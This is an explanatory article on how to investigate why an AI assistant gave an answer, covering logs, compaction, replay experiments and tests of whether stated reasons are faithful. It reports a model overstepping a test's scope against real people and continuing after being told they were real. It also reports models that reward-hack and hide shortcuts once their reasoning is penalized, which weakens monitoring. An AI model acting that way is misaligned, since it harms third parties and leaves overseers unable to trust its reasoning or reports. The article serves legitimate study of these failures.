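Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The software divides the model's score for each token by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities:

p(token) ∝ exp(score / T)

A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. If "no" has a 20% chance and "yes" has an 80% chance at temperature 1, "no" has a 33% chance at temperature 2.

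Filters can badly mislead an investigator. If a filter replaced the model's "yes" with a "no", studying the model's input won't explain the "no", because the model didn't write it.

The visible transcript can also contain messages that the model didn't have in full when it replied. When a conversation gets too long, software often replaces the older messages with a summary, which is known as compaction. The customer can still read the originals, but the model has only the summary, which may be wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a serious example from a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. An automatic summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people.

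Hidden reasoning can make up nearly all of what a model writes. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) asked 13 models to work out why other assistants had failed at their tasks. One of them, Grok 4.7, wrote an average of about 39,000 tokens per case, with fewer than 200 in the answer. Some developers provide only a summary of the reasoning. In one part of the AISI investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues had many runs of two models with summarized reasoning, but made separate runs with the full text to study how the models reasoned. Even the full text is only evidence about how a model reached its answer, and its reliability has to be assessed separately.

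The shop's own log may also be incomplete. If the shop uses a model through an online service, it can record only what the service returns, which may not include the full reasoning or the filter's decisions.

### One transcript, two causes

Suppose two customers of the invented shop ask about returning opened headphones and are refused, and their visible transcripts match word for word. For the first customer, the search finds passage B, which bans the return. For the second, the search misses passage B, but the assistant looks up the order and finds that the headphones arrived 45 days ago, past the 30-day limit in passage A. If the headphones had still been sealed, the first customer could have returned them, but the second couldn't have.

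The two cases differ in their full logs. The second log has an order record and no passage B, so the model can't have taken its refusal from passage B in that conversation. A complete log is most useful for ruling out causes like this. The visible transcript can't do so because it leaves out most of the input, though either record can rule out anything that came after the answer.

Neither log shows which parts of the available information the model used. If the second log had contained passage B as well as the order record, it would look the same whichever one caused the refusal. It also wouldn't show what the assistant would have said if either had been missing.

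Sometimes the text doesn't even show whether an assistant did its job. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied 660 runs in which an agent, an assistant that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, served simulated airline and shop customers. A run counted as a success only if the database was correct at the end. Successful and failed runs could both end with the same polite hand-off to a human employee.

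A language model that judged the runs called 99% of them failures. In pairs of one failed and one successful run, it was more confident of failure in the failed run only 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The judge was a fairly small model with a single prompt, so a stronger one might do better. A measure of unusual internal activity in the agent ranked such pairs correctly 79% of the time, compared with 55% for a similar measure of its wording. Some of the information about failures was therefore present in the agent's internal activity but hard to find in its messages.

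### One draw from a distribution

A complete log still records only one of the replies the assistant might have given. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe the sampling of each token as

next token = the token with the highest value of (score + noise)

The score depends on the text so far and on the model. The noise is a fresh random number for each possible token, drawn so that each token is chosen with its assigned probability. With different noise, the same log could have ended in a different reply. The reply doesn't determine the exact noise, because many different values would have led to the same token.

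A single transcript can miss behavior that occurs in other runs of the same test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope of the AISI test in 9 of 43 runs. Someone who read one of the 43 transcripts at random would have had a 79% chance of seeing no such actions.

### Why reruns differ at temperature zero

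Replies to the same prompt can differ even with the temperature set to zero, which should remove the randomness because the software then always picks the token with the highest score. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note this about the DeepSeek model they used in their experiments for *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*.

A common reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 plus 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

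A model performs an enormous number of additions for every token, and the order in which it adds the numbers can slightly change the result because of rounding. Online services usually process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect that order. The differences are tiny, but if "No" and "Unfortunately" have almost the same score as the first word, rounding can decide which one the model produces. The model then generates the rest of the reply based on that word. A company that runs its own model can use software that always adds in the same order, although this tends to be slower.

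The input may also have changed without anyone noticing. The system instructions might include today's date, or someone may have edited the help pages. If the assistant has a memory, a customer who repeats a question may get an answer that draws on the first conversation.

### Silent model updates

A product name often refers to whatever version the developer currently runs, so a rerun may test a different model from the one that gave the answer. Canale and Soulis list this as a limitation of their experiments. They could keep the open-weight models fixed, but not the ones they accessed through an online service.

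Suppose the invented assistant refused the headphones in 90% of runs in March, and an update in May cut this to 10%. In June, an engineer removes passage B, reruns the question and gets a "yes". The engineer compares this with the "no" in the March transcript and concludes that passage B caused the refusal. But after the update, the assistant would probably have said "yes" even with passage B in place.

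Rerunning the unchanged input in June would expose the mistake, because the assistant would no longer give the original answer. But if it still refused 90% of the time, that wouldn't rule out the mistake, because a new model might reach the same answer in another way. Once the developer withdraws the old version, reruns can only show how its successor behaves.

### From record to cause

In a replay experiment, an engineer restores the assistant to a recorded point, changes one thing, lets the assistant continue several times, and compares the results with those of reruns in which nothing was changed.

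Restoring the assistant takes more than pasting the old messages into a new chat. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) replay a search agent's decisions by restoring the state of its tools, including details hidden from the agent, such as which search index is in use. The same fixed model then finishes the original and altered versions of the run.

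At the invented shop, the engineer should reuse the recorded order data, because a new lookup might show that the customer has since sent the headphones back. If a change leads the assistant to make a tool call it didn't make originally, the log has no result for that call. The engineer then needs a copy of the shop's systems as they were, or a program that simulates them. Running the replay on the live system could issue a real refund.

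Here are invented results for the headphones question, with 20 runs of each version. The ranges are rough 95% intervals.

| Version | Runs that answered "no" | Change from the unchanged version |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 of 20 | |
| Passage B replaced with neutral text | 3 of 20 | −75 points (−95 to −55) |
| Passage C replaced with neutral text | 17 of 20 | −5 points (−25 to +15) |

Passage B clearly matters. The result for passage C is compatible with no effect, but also with a shift of up to 25 points toward "yes". Narrowing the range to about 5 points either way would take roughly 330 runs of each version.

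The unchanged runs are essential. The assistant answered "yes" in two of them, so an engineer who replaced passage C and ran the assistant only once might have got a "yes" by chance and concluded that passage C caused the refusal.

Li and colleagues show how large this problem can be. They had language models play Werewolf, a game in which players argue and vote about who is secretly a werewolf, and then replayed days of the game from saved points. With nothing changed, 14.2% of the votes and 9.3% of the night actions differed from the original game.

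When the researchers rewrote one player's messages in simpler language, about 16% of the other players' votes differed from the original game. This was only 2.1 points more than in replays with unchanged messages, and the interval for that difference includes zero. A comparison with the original game alone would make it look as if the simpler language changed one vote in six.

A replay result, like an attribution score, depends on what replaces the original. Meng and colleagues choose the replacement using only what came before the decision. An engineer who chooses one after seeing which replacements change the answer risks arranging the comparison to give the expected result.

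### The effect on this run and the effect on average

The 75-point drop in the invented example describes many runs, but the customer wants to know whether one particular "no" would have been a "yes" without passage B. Nobody can recover the noise from the original run, so reruns can only narrow the possible answers.

Let p be the rate of "no" with passage B and q the rate without it. Among the runs that said "no" with passage B, the share that would have said "yes" without it is

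at least (p − q) / p, and at most (1 − q) / p or 1, whichever is smaller

With p = 0.90 and q = 0.15, this gives between 83% and 94%, so passage B very probably made the difference for this customer. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the range is 33% to 100%. More reruns would then give more precise estimates of the two rates, but they wouldn't show whether passage B made the difference in the original run.

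Pona and colleagues narrow this down with further assumptions. Earlier methods estimated the noise behind each token and reused it in the changed situation, which makes the same token more likely to appear again. This can go wrong if the token's meaning changes. In their example, an agent in a text game picks option 2, which means hiding from a bear. In the changed scene, option 2 means facing a lion, and reusing the noise makes this reckless choice more likely. Their method instead carries over the meaning of the original choice, caution, so the result depends on how someone sorts replies into meanings.

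### ReplayRCA

Canale and Soulis use replay to test how well models can find the mistake in a failed run. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, in which agents read policies, look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. Their October 2026 results cover 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps. A second model, the diagnoser, reads the whole run and is told that it failed, but not why. It names one step and the one action the agent should have taken there instead.

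Software then restores the state just before that step by repeating every recorded action and checking that each result is identical. It carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue on its own, five times. The score is

repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

The second rate comes from five more continuations, in which the software repeats the agent's own action at the same step. The software deletes or shortens any free text in the diagnoser's replacement action, so the diagnoser can't use it to pass advice to the agent.

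The highest-scoring of the 13 diagnosers, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest-scoring raised it by 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the scores don't support a ranking. Anthropic's models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, so the comparison wasn't quite even. On five of the failures, no model succeeded.

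In the unchanged continuations, the software picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, and the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. If these chance successes weren't subtracted from the scores, a diagnosis that changed nothing would seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

In one run of 44 steps, the agent handled a customer's claim for late deliveries, and the final check found that the required email was missing or incomplete. These are some of the changes the models proposed:

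| Proposed change | Success after the change | Success after the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Step 43: send a corrected email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Changing the refund did harm because the new amount was probably wrong and couldn't be undone. With the original refund, the agent wrote a new email at the next step and often got it right. A difference of three successes to none, as at step 34, could still be chance (p = 0.17), because five continuations are very few to judge a single change by.

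A successful repair doesn't by itself identify the original mistake. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy would fix the run, and so would correcting the refund. An operator can use either repair to rescue the task, but step 5 matters more to someone who wants to know why the agent went wrong.

Diagnoses of single runs were also hard to reproduce. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, it chose the same step in only 74% of them, and its repair score for a given failure changed by 21 points on average.

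### Why labels favor the last step

Most earlier benchmarks score a diagnosis by whether it names the step an annotator marked as decisive. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time in the data they examined.

This result reflects how the failures were labeled more than how the agents behaved. Many agents fail by giving up while the task is still possible, so no single step ruined the run. By convention, the label then goes on the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end. To find out how often a step was decisive, the researchers replayed the agents' actions on a fresh database and looked for one that made the correct outcome unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a step. On those 66, naming the last step did little better than chance.

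They recommend reporting how much a method gains over such rules:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule that uses only position

By this measure, the tested methods showed no gain on failures where the agent gave up, but several published systems kept a clear advantage on other kinds of failure.

Naming the last step works much less well when answers are scored by replay. In Canale and Soulis's test, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last one. The last step is still the right choice for some failures. When models could choose any step and chose the last, the agent went on to succeed 90% of the time.

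Agreement between models can't replace a replay either. If the benchmark had rewarded models for naming the step most other models named, GPT-6 Astra would have come first instead of eighth. These results come from one simulated workplace, and a single agent model produced 41 of the 62 failures, so the exact numbers may differ in other settings.

### Replaying a real incident

AISI used replay to investigate its own test, in which Mythos 5 acted against real people uninvolved in the exercise. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. In the log, the model had described these people as simulated, which was an obvious possible cause of its actions. If the model acted because of this belief, telling it that the people were real should have stopped it.

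Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the task from a summary of the record, made just before a key action. They made up to 16 edits indicating that the person affected was real and not part of the test. They then ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16.

With about four edits, the model would usually say, if asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 edits, it continued in all 25 runs, so the mistaken belief in the log was probably not necessary for it to continue, at least from that point on. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to proceed, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

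None of the experiment's runs exactly repeated the original incident. A simulator produced the results of the model's tool calls, and the researchers had reworded the automatic summary to be more neutral and accurate, even in otherwise unedited runs. So the experiment compares different amounts of added information quite well, but it can't show how much the original wording contributed. The replay also began after the model had made its plan, and the same information might have had more effect earlier.

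The researchers also tested other models on the same edited records. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't continue in any run, possibly in part because it more often suspected an alignment test. Someone who had only this newer model could have replayed the record many times without seeing the conduct they were trying to explain.

### Logging and explanation duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires much less than a replay needs, and its main logging duties cover only high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Under Article 86, when a deployer bases a decision on certain high-risk systems, the people affected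 have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. None of these articles expressly requires a record of the full prompt or a test of what would have changed the result. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 applies only to listed uses, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. An assistant that answers questions about returning headphones is unlikely to count as high-risk.

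## The reasons an assistant gives for its own answer

A customer who can't see the shop's log can still ask the assistant why it refused the return. In the invented example, it might reply, "Because we don't take back opened audio products." Asking takes almost no effort, and the reply is easy to read. How far to trust the reason depends partly on whether the model wrote it before or after the answer.

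### Before the answer and after it

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. That reasoning is part of the text from which the model generates the answer, so it can influence the answer. An explanation that the customer asks for afterwards can't have influenced the answer, because the model generates it later, from the conversation so far, including the "no". If an engineer changed that "no" to "yes" in the record and then asked why, the model might well justify the "yes" with the 30-day rule.

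The model may also have less information when it explains an answer than when it wrote it, because software may remove the earlier reasoning or the retrieved passages before the follow-up question. A newer version of the model may also write the explanation.

Still, a model could have real access to its earlier processing. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute a set of vectors for every token they read. The model can use those vectors when it processes later tokens, and the vectors for a token depend only on the text up to that point. So if neither the text nor the model has changed, the vectors for passage B are the same during the explanation as they were when the model produced the "no", apart from rounding. They could contain information about why a "no" was likely, but not the random draw that picked "no" over "yes".

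*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines the "privileged access hypothesis" as the idea that a model stores information about its own computation and can use it to explain itself. Explaining a rule-based program doesn't require this hypothesis, because the program can display the rule it executed.

Researchers usually test the idea by checking whether a model describes itself better than an outsider could. The results are mixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Binder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and it did better than an outside model given the same behavioral data. But Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models'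 probabilities. In a 2026 study, models also predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted that of other models.

Even a correct self-description may not come from introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using random weights, then asked for the weights in a separate conversation. Because the weights were random, the models could not guess them from common sense, and the reports of models without the fine-tuning were unrelated to them (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01). Because the conversation was separate, the fine-tuned models also could not work out the weights from their own choices. But fine-tuning may have taught them a fact about themselves that they then recalled, just as someone who has often been told that they snore can report it accurately without ever having noticed it.

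Training may strengthen whatever access a model has to its own workings. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models learned from a fixed set of explanations while their behavior drifted, and they ended up describing their new behavior more accurately than those explanations did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model can also learn to describe its internal mechanisms, which is harder than describing its outputs.

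None of this guarantees that an ordinary assistant's stated reason is true. People's stated reasons can be false too. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test of stated reasons plants a cause and checks whether the model mentions it. It usually has four steps:

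1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint toward a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks it is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the stated reasoning credits the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chain of thought in 2023, using models that are now long outdated. The models followed the planted cues but generally gave other reasons for their answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering, and these models usually did not acknowledge the cues they had used.

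*Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint, following Chen and colleagues. One cites a professor, one refers to an answer the model supposedly gave earlier, and one moves the target answer to position A every time. Another puts the answer in hidden metadata, another puts it in a grading script, and the last describes it as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key. For each question, all six point to the same wrong answer so the hints can be compared fairly. Some are more explicit than Chen and colleagues' versions, which may make models both follow them and mention them more often. A rate of acknowledgment therefore applies to the particular set of hints tested.

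Random variation between replies complicates step 3, as it does in replay experiments. If a model picks C in 5% of runs without the hint and in 25% with it, the hint may have had no effect on up to a fifth of the C answers given with it, and reasoning that leaves it out would be correct in those cases.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes step 4. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a mention can also mislead, because a model may bring up the professor only in a final check, after other steps have settled the answer. In the shop example, suppose the customer writes, "My brother thinks opened audio gear can't come back." This might draw the model's attention to passage B, and the model might then reason correctly from passage B to "no" without mentioning the brother. Its reasoning would be incomplete, but the steps in it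 could still be the ones that led to the answer. The experiments behind this argument used three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Some models mention the hint quite openly. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told open models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families that a professor, a friend or a dog thought the answer was X. One small model reasoned, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is." The effect of a hint followed a simple pattern, a roughly constant shift in the log-odds of the hinted answer:

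log[p / (1 − p)] with the hint ≈ log[p / (1 − p)] without it + shift

If a remark raised an answer's log-odds by 2, a 1% chance would become 7% and a 10% chance would become 45%. The same remark can therefore decide one question and barely affect another, and a mention of the dog in the reasoning doesn't show which happened. The shift persisted when Guo and colleagues declared the source inaccurate or warned the model not to trust it. A model might write that it will disregard a hint and still be influenced by it.

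### Editing the reasoning

A second test keeps the question the same and changes the reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then had the model answer from there. The answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

Suppose the invented assistant reasons: "The customer bought the headphones 20 days ago, which is within 30 days. But passage B excludes opened audio products, and headphones are audio products. So no." An engineer could delete everything after the first sentence and make the model answer immediately. A "yes" would show that the later sentences mattered. If the model is allowed to keep reasoning, it will probably write the missing sentences again, and the test will show very little.

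In Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), 13 models of very different sizes completed mathematical reasoning into which the researchers had inserted five kinds of changes:

| Change to the reasoning | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 50–60% loss in small models, much less in large ones |
| Wrong unit conversion | More than 5% loss even in midsized models |
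| Skipped steps | About 10% loss in small models |
| Sycophancy (deferring to a wrong suggestion) | About 10% loss in small models |
| Unnecessary extra steps | 0–6% loss, even in the smallest models |

The large loss from arithmetic errors shows that small models' answers depend on the written steps. The result for large models is harder to interpret, because a model could get the right answer despite a planted error either by ignoring its reasoning or by reading it closely and correcting the mistake.

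*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models mostly kept their answers when researchers altered their reasoning, but the changes significantly affected how efficiently they reasoned. This suggests the models were at least reacting to the changed text. They were also sensitive to its style, which shouldn't matter if only the logic counts.

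Editing a model's reasoning can also test the explanation it gives afterwards. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a thought that told the model to leave something out of its answer, with either a plausible or an extreme reason. For a question to which Einstein was an obvious answer, the plausible reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and the extreme one was that he was human and the model hated humans. As the title indicates, the inserted thoughts changed the answers, but the models' later explanations didn't acknowledge this. When the reasoning and the later explanation conflict, an engineer should therefore give more weight to the reasoning.

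The cause given in the reasoning itself can still be wrong. For example, the model in the replay of the AISI incident had described the people affected as simulated, but it continued after the researchers had made clear that they were real.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Hint tests only work on models that follow hints. Mayne and colleagues argue that following hints is increasingly rare among the strongest models, which leaves these tests with less to measure. Their February 2026 study instead uses the observer test, which credits an explanation only for improving predictions of the model's answers to related questions.

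The researchers gave 18 models yes-or-no questions based on seven datasets. One question asked whether a described patient had heart disease, and another asked whether a described employee was about to leave. Each model gave an answer and an explanation in random order, so the study mixes explanations written before the answer with ones written after it. The researchers then picked a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features, such as the patient's age. There were 7,000 such pairs, and five language models acted as the observers.

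The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

score = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the score is one third. All 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%, and their explanations raised observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The results were similar when observers read the models' chain of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

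Randomness in a model's replies limits these scores, because nobody can reliably predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect observer would have scored 77.8%, but the actual score was 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

The benefit also depended on the subject. Explanations helped most with diabetes predictions (42.8%) and least with moral dilemmas (6.0%). In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A preference for sparing women would explain both choices, but the stated principle explains only the first.

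Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these cases may reflect a random answer to the second question rather than a false explanation of the first answer.

There was little sign that the explanations concealed socially sensitive reasons. When the models predicted a person's income, misleading explanations were more common if education or occupation had changed between the two cases, but changes in sex, race or age made no difference. The explanations seem to have been less accurate about how the models used the relevant facts than about their use of sensitive ones.

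The researchers tested whether the explanations contained self-knowledge by replacing each one with an explanation from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

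A model's own explanations were consistently better than another model's, which is evidence that a model has privileged access to how it reaches its answers. But the other model's explanations gave about 90% of the same benefit, so any capable model that knew the question and the answer could have provided most of what made the explanations useful. The shared part is probably sensible reasons that many models would give, such as chest pain being a sign of heart disease.

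### How stated reasons can be useful and incomplete

These results fit with the hint tests, because the two kinds of test change different things. Return to the customer whose brother thinks opened audio gear can't come back, and suppose the remark really did make a refusal more likely. The assistant explains only that the shop doesn't take back opened audio products. An observer then has to predict its answers to four altered messages:

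| Altered message | Does the explanation help? |
|---|---|
| The headphones are still sealed | Yes, it points to a return being allowed |
| The item is an opened laptop | Yes, it points to a return being allowed |
| The customer bought the headphones five days ago | Yes, it rules out the date as the reason |
| The customer doesn't mention the brother | No, it suggests that nothing will change |

Averaged over the four messages, the explanation is useful. A hint test uses only the last message and counts the explanation as unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues took their altered cases from ordinary data that contained no hints, so their score couldn't detect when an explanation left out a hint. Hint tests include only cases where the hint changed the answer, so they don't measure how often ordinary explanations leave out a cause.

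Which result matters more depends on the use. An engineer who wants a first guess at how the shop's assistant handles similar returns can reasonably start with its explanation. Someone investigating whether an improper influence affected a particular answer can't rule it out just because the explanation doesn't mention it, since the tests have found the most failures in disclosing such influences. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They tested only models with no obvious reason to misreport, and only yes-or-no answers.

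### Comparing stated reasons with SHAP

Another approach compares a model's stated reasons with its SHAP scores. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) did this with four open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models estimated the chance that a company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan, or that a finance worker's license would expire.

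The researchers computed SHAP scores for 250 cases per task and checked how each feature's score changed as its value increased. They classed a feature's effect as positive if the correlation between its value and its SHAP score was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. They then asked the model which of the three it expected, with or without a brief reason. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

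| Model | Agreement with SHAP, no reason requested | Agreement with SHAP, reason requested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |

AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models can't identify a feature's effect without examples. They suspect that the models respond to the words in a feature's name, such as "profit" or "cash", and suggest repeating the test with neutral names.

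However, the models may not have been describing themselves. They were given the name of one feature and asked what impact it would have "on the classification task". A model could treat this as a question about real companies, answer it correctly, and still use the feature differently in its own predictions. The prompt also didn't refer to any individual prediction, so the results provide little evidence about explanations of single answers.

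SHAP could also be the one that is wrong. In the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, it was often no better than guessing at predicting which way a model's output would move. The scores here were also rough estimates from four random orders of the features. And a single correlation can't describe a feature that raises the risk at both very low and very high values. To settle a disagreement about debt, one would have to raise a company's debt in the prompt, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the predicted bankruptcy risk rises or falls.

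In the second comparison, *From Scoring to Explanations* (June 2026), Bueno, Bühler and colleagues do look at single outputs. They had models read transcripts of elementary school math lessons and rate the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. They fine-tuned eight smaller models and used SHAP to find the ten sentences that most affected each rating. They also asked nine larger models to rate the same transcripts and, in a separate prompt, to list the ten most influential sentences.

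The two sets shared only one or two sentences out of ten. Two random selections of ten from a 100-sentence transcript would share one on average. But the SHAP scores described one group of models and the lists came from another, so the two sets could differ even if both were completely accurate.

Bueno and colleagues also removed the ten sentences one by one and had the same model rate the transcript again. They conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the models' own lists, but their averages don't clearly show this. Removing a sentence that SHAP had chosen lowered the rating by an average of 0.018 across the eight smaller models, while removing one that the larger models had listed themselves lowered it by an average of 0.017. The largest effect, 0.039, came from removing sentences that Qwen3-235B had listed itself. Removing random sentences from the same model's transcripts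 had an effect of −0.004.

This measure also lets opposite changes cancel, because the average of ten successive changes equals the first rating minus the last, divided by ten. A method that correctly picks five sentences that raised the rating and five that lowered it by the same amount scores 0. The fine-tuned models also gave nearly the same rating to most transcripts, so a change of 0.02 means more for them than for models whose ratings varied widely. Even the best fine-tuned model was no more accurate than always giving the median rating.

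However, removing the single sentence that SHAP had ranked highest for a smaller model often changed the larger models' ratings a lot, so the larger models' lists may have left out sentences that affected those ratings. The clearest comparison would use SHAP and a stated list on the same model. The MExGen tests made this comparison, and the model's own ranking never did better.

### When training penalizes the reasoning text

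All these tests examine a model as it is, but training can change what a model writes in its reasoning. During training, a model may find reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. If its reasoning mentions the shortcut, a developer might be tempted to penalize that reasoning.

Google had a training run in which this happened by accident, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. It was a small run that wasn't part of any production model. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

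| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved when it was getting worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less.

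By a rough calculation, all of the growth was in hacks that weren't mentioned in the reasoning. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. That drop is much smaller than the 61% fall in hacking-related words, so mentions of shortcuts may also have become briefer or less obvious.

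For a reader of reasoning text, the main effect is that not finding a shortcut mentioned becomes weaker evidence that the model didn't take one. Suppose that a model takes a shortcut in 20 of every 100 answers, and that its reasoning never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. If the reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance that the model took one is 2.7% when 11.2% of shortcuts go unmentioned, and 8.3% when 36.4% do. In both cases, a mention is still strong evidence that the model took a shortcut, and even at the end of Google's run, the reasoning mentioned almost two thirds of them.

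Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A shop that uses a model through an online service has to take the developer's word for this, because the reasoning doesn't show whether training rewarded or penalized its content. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet.
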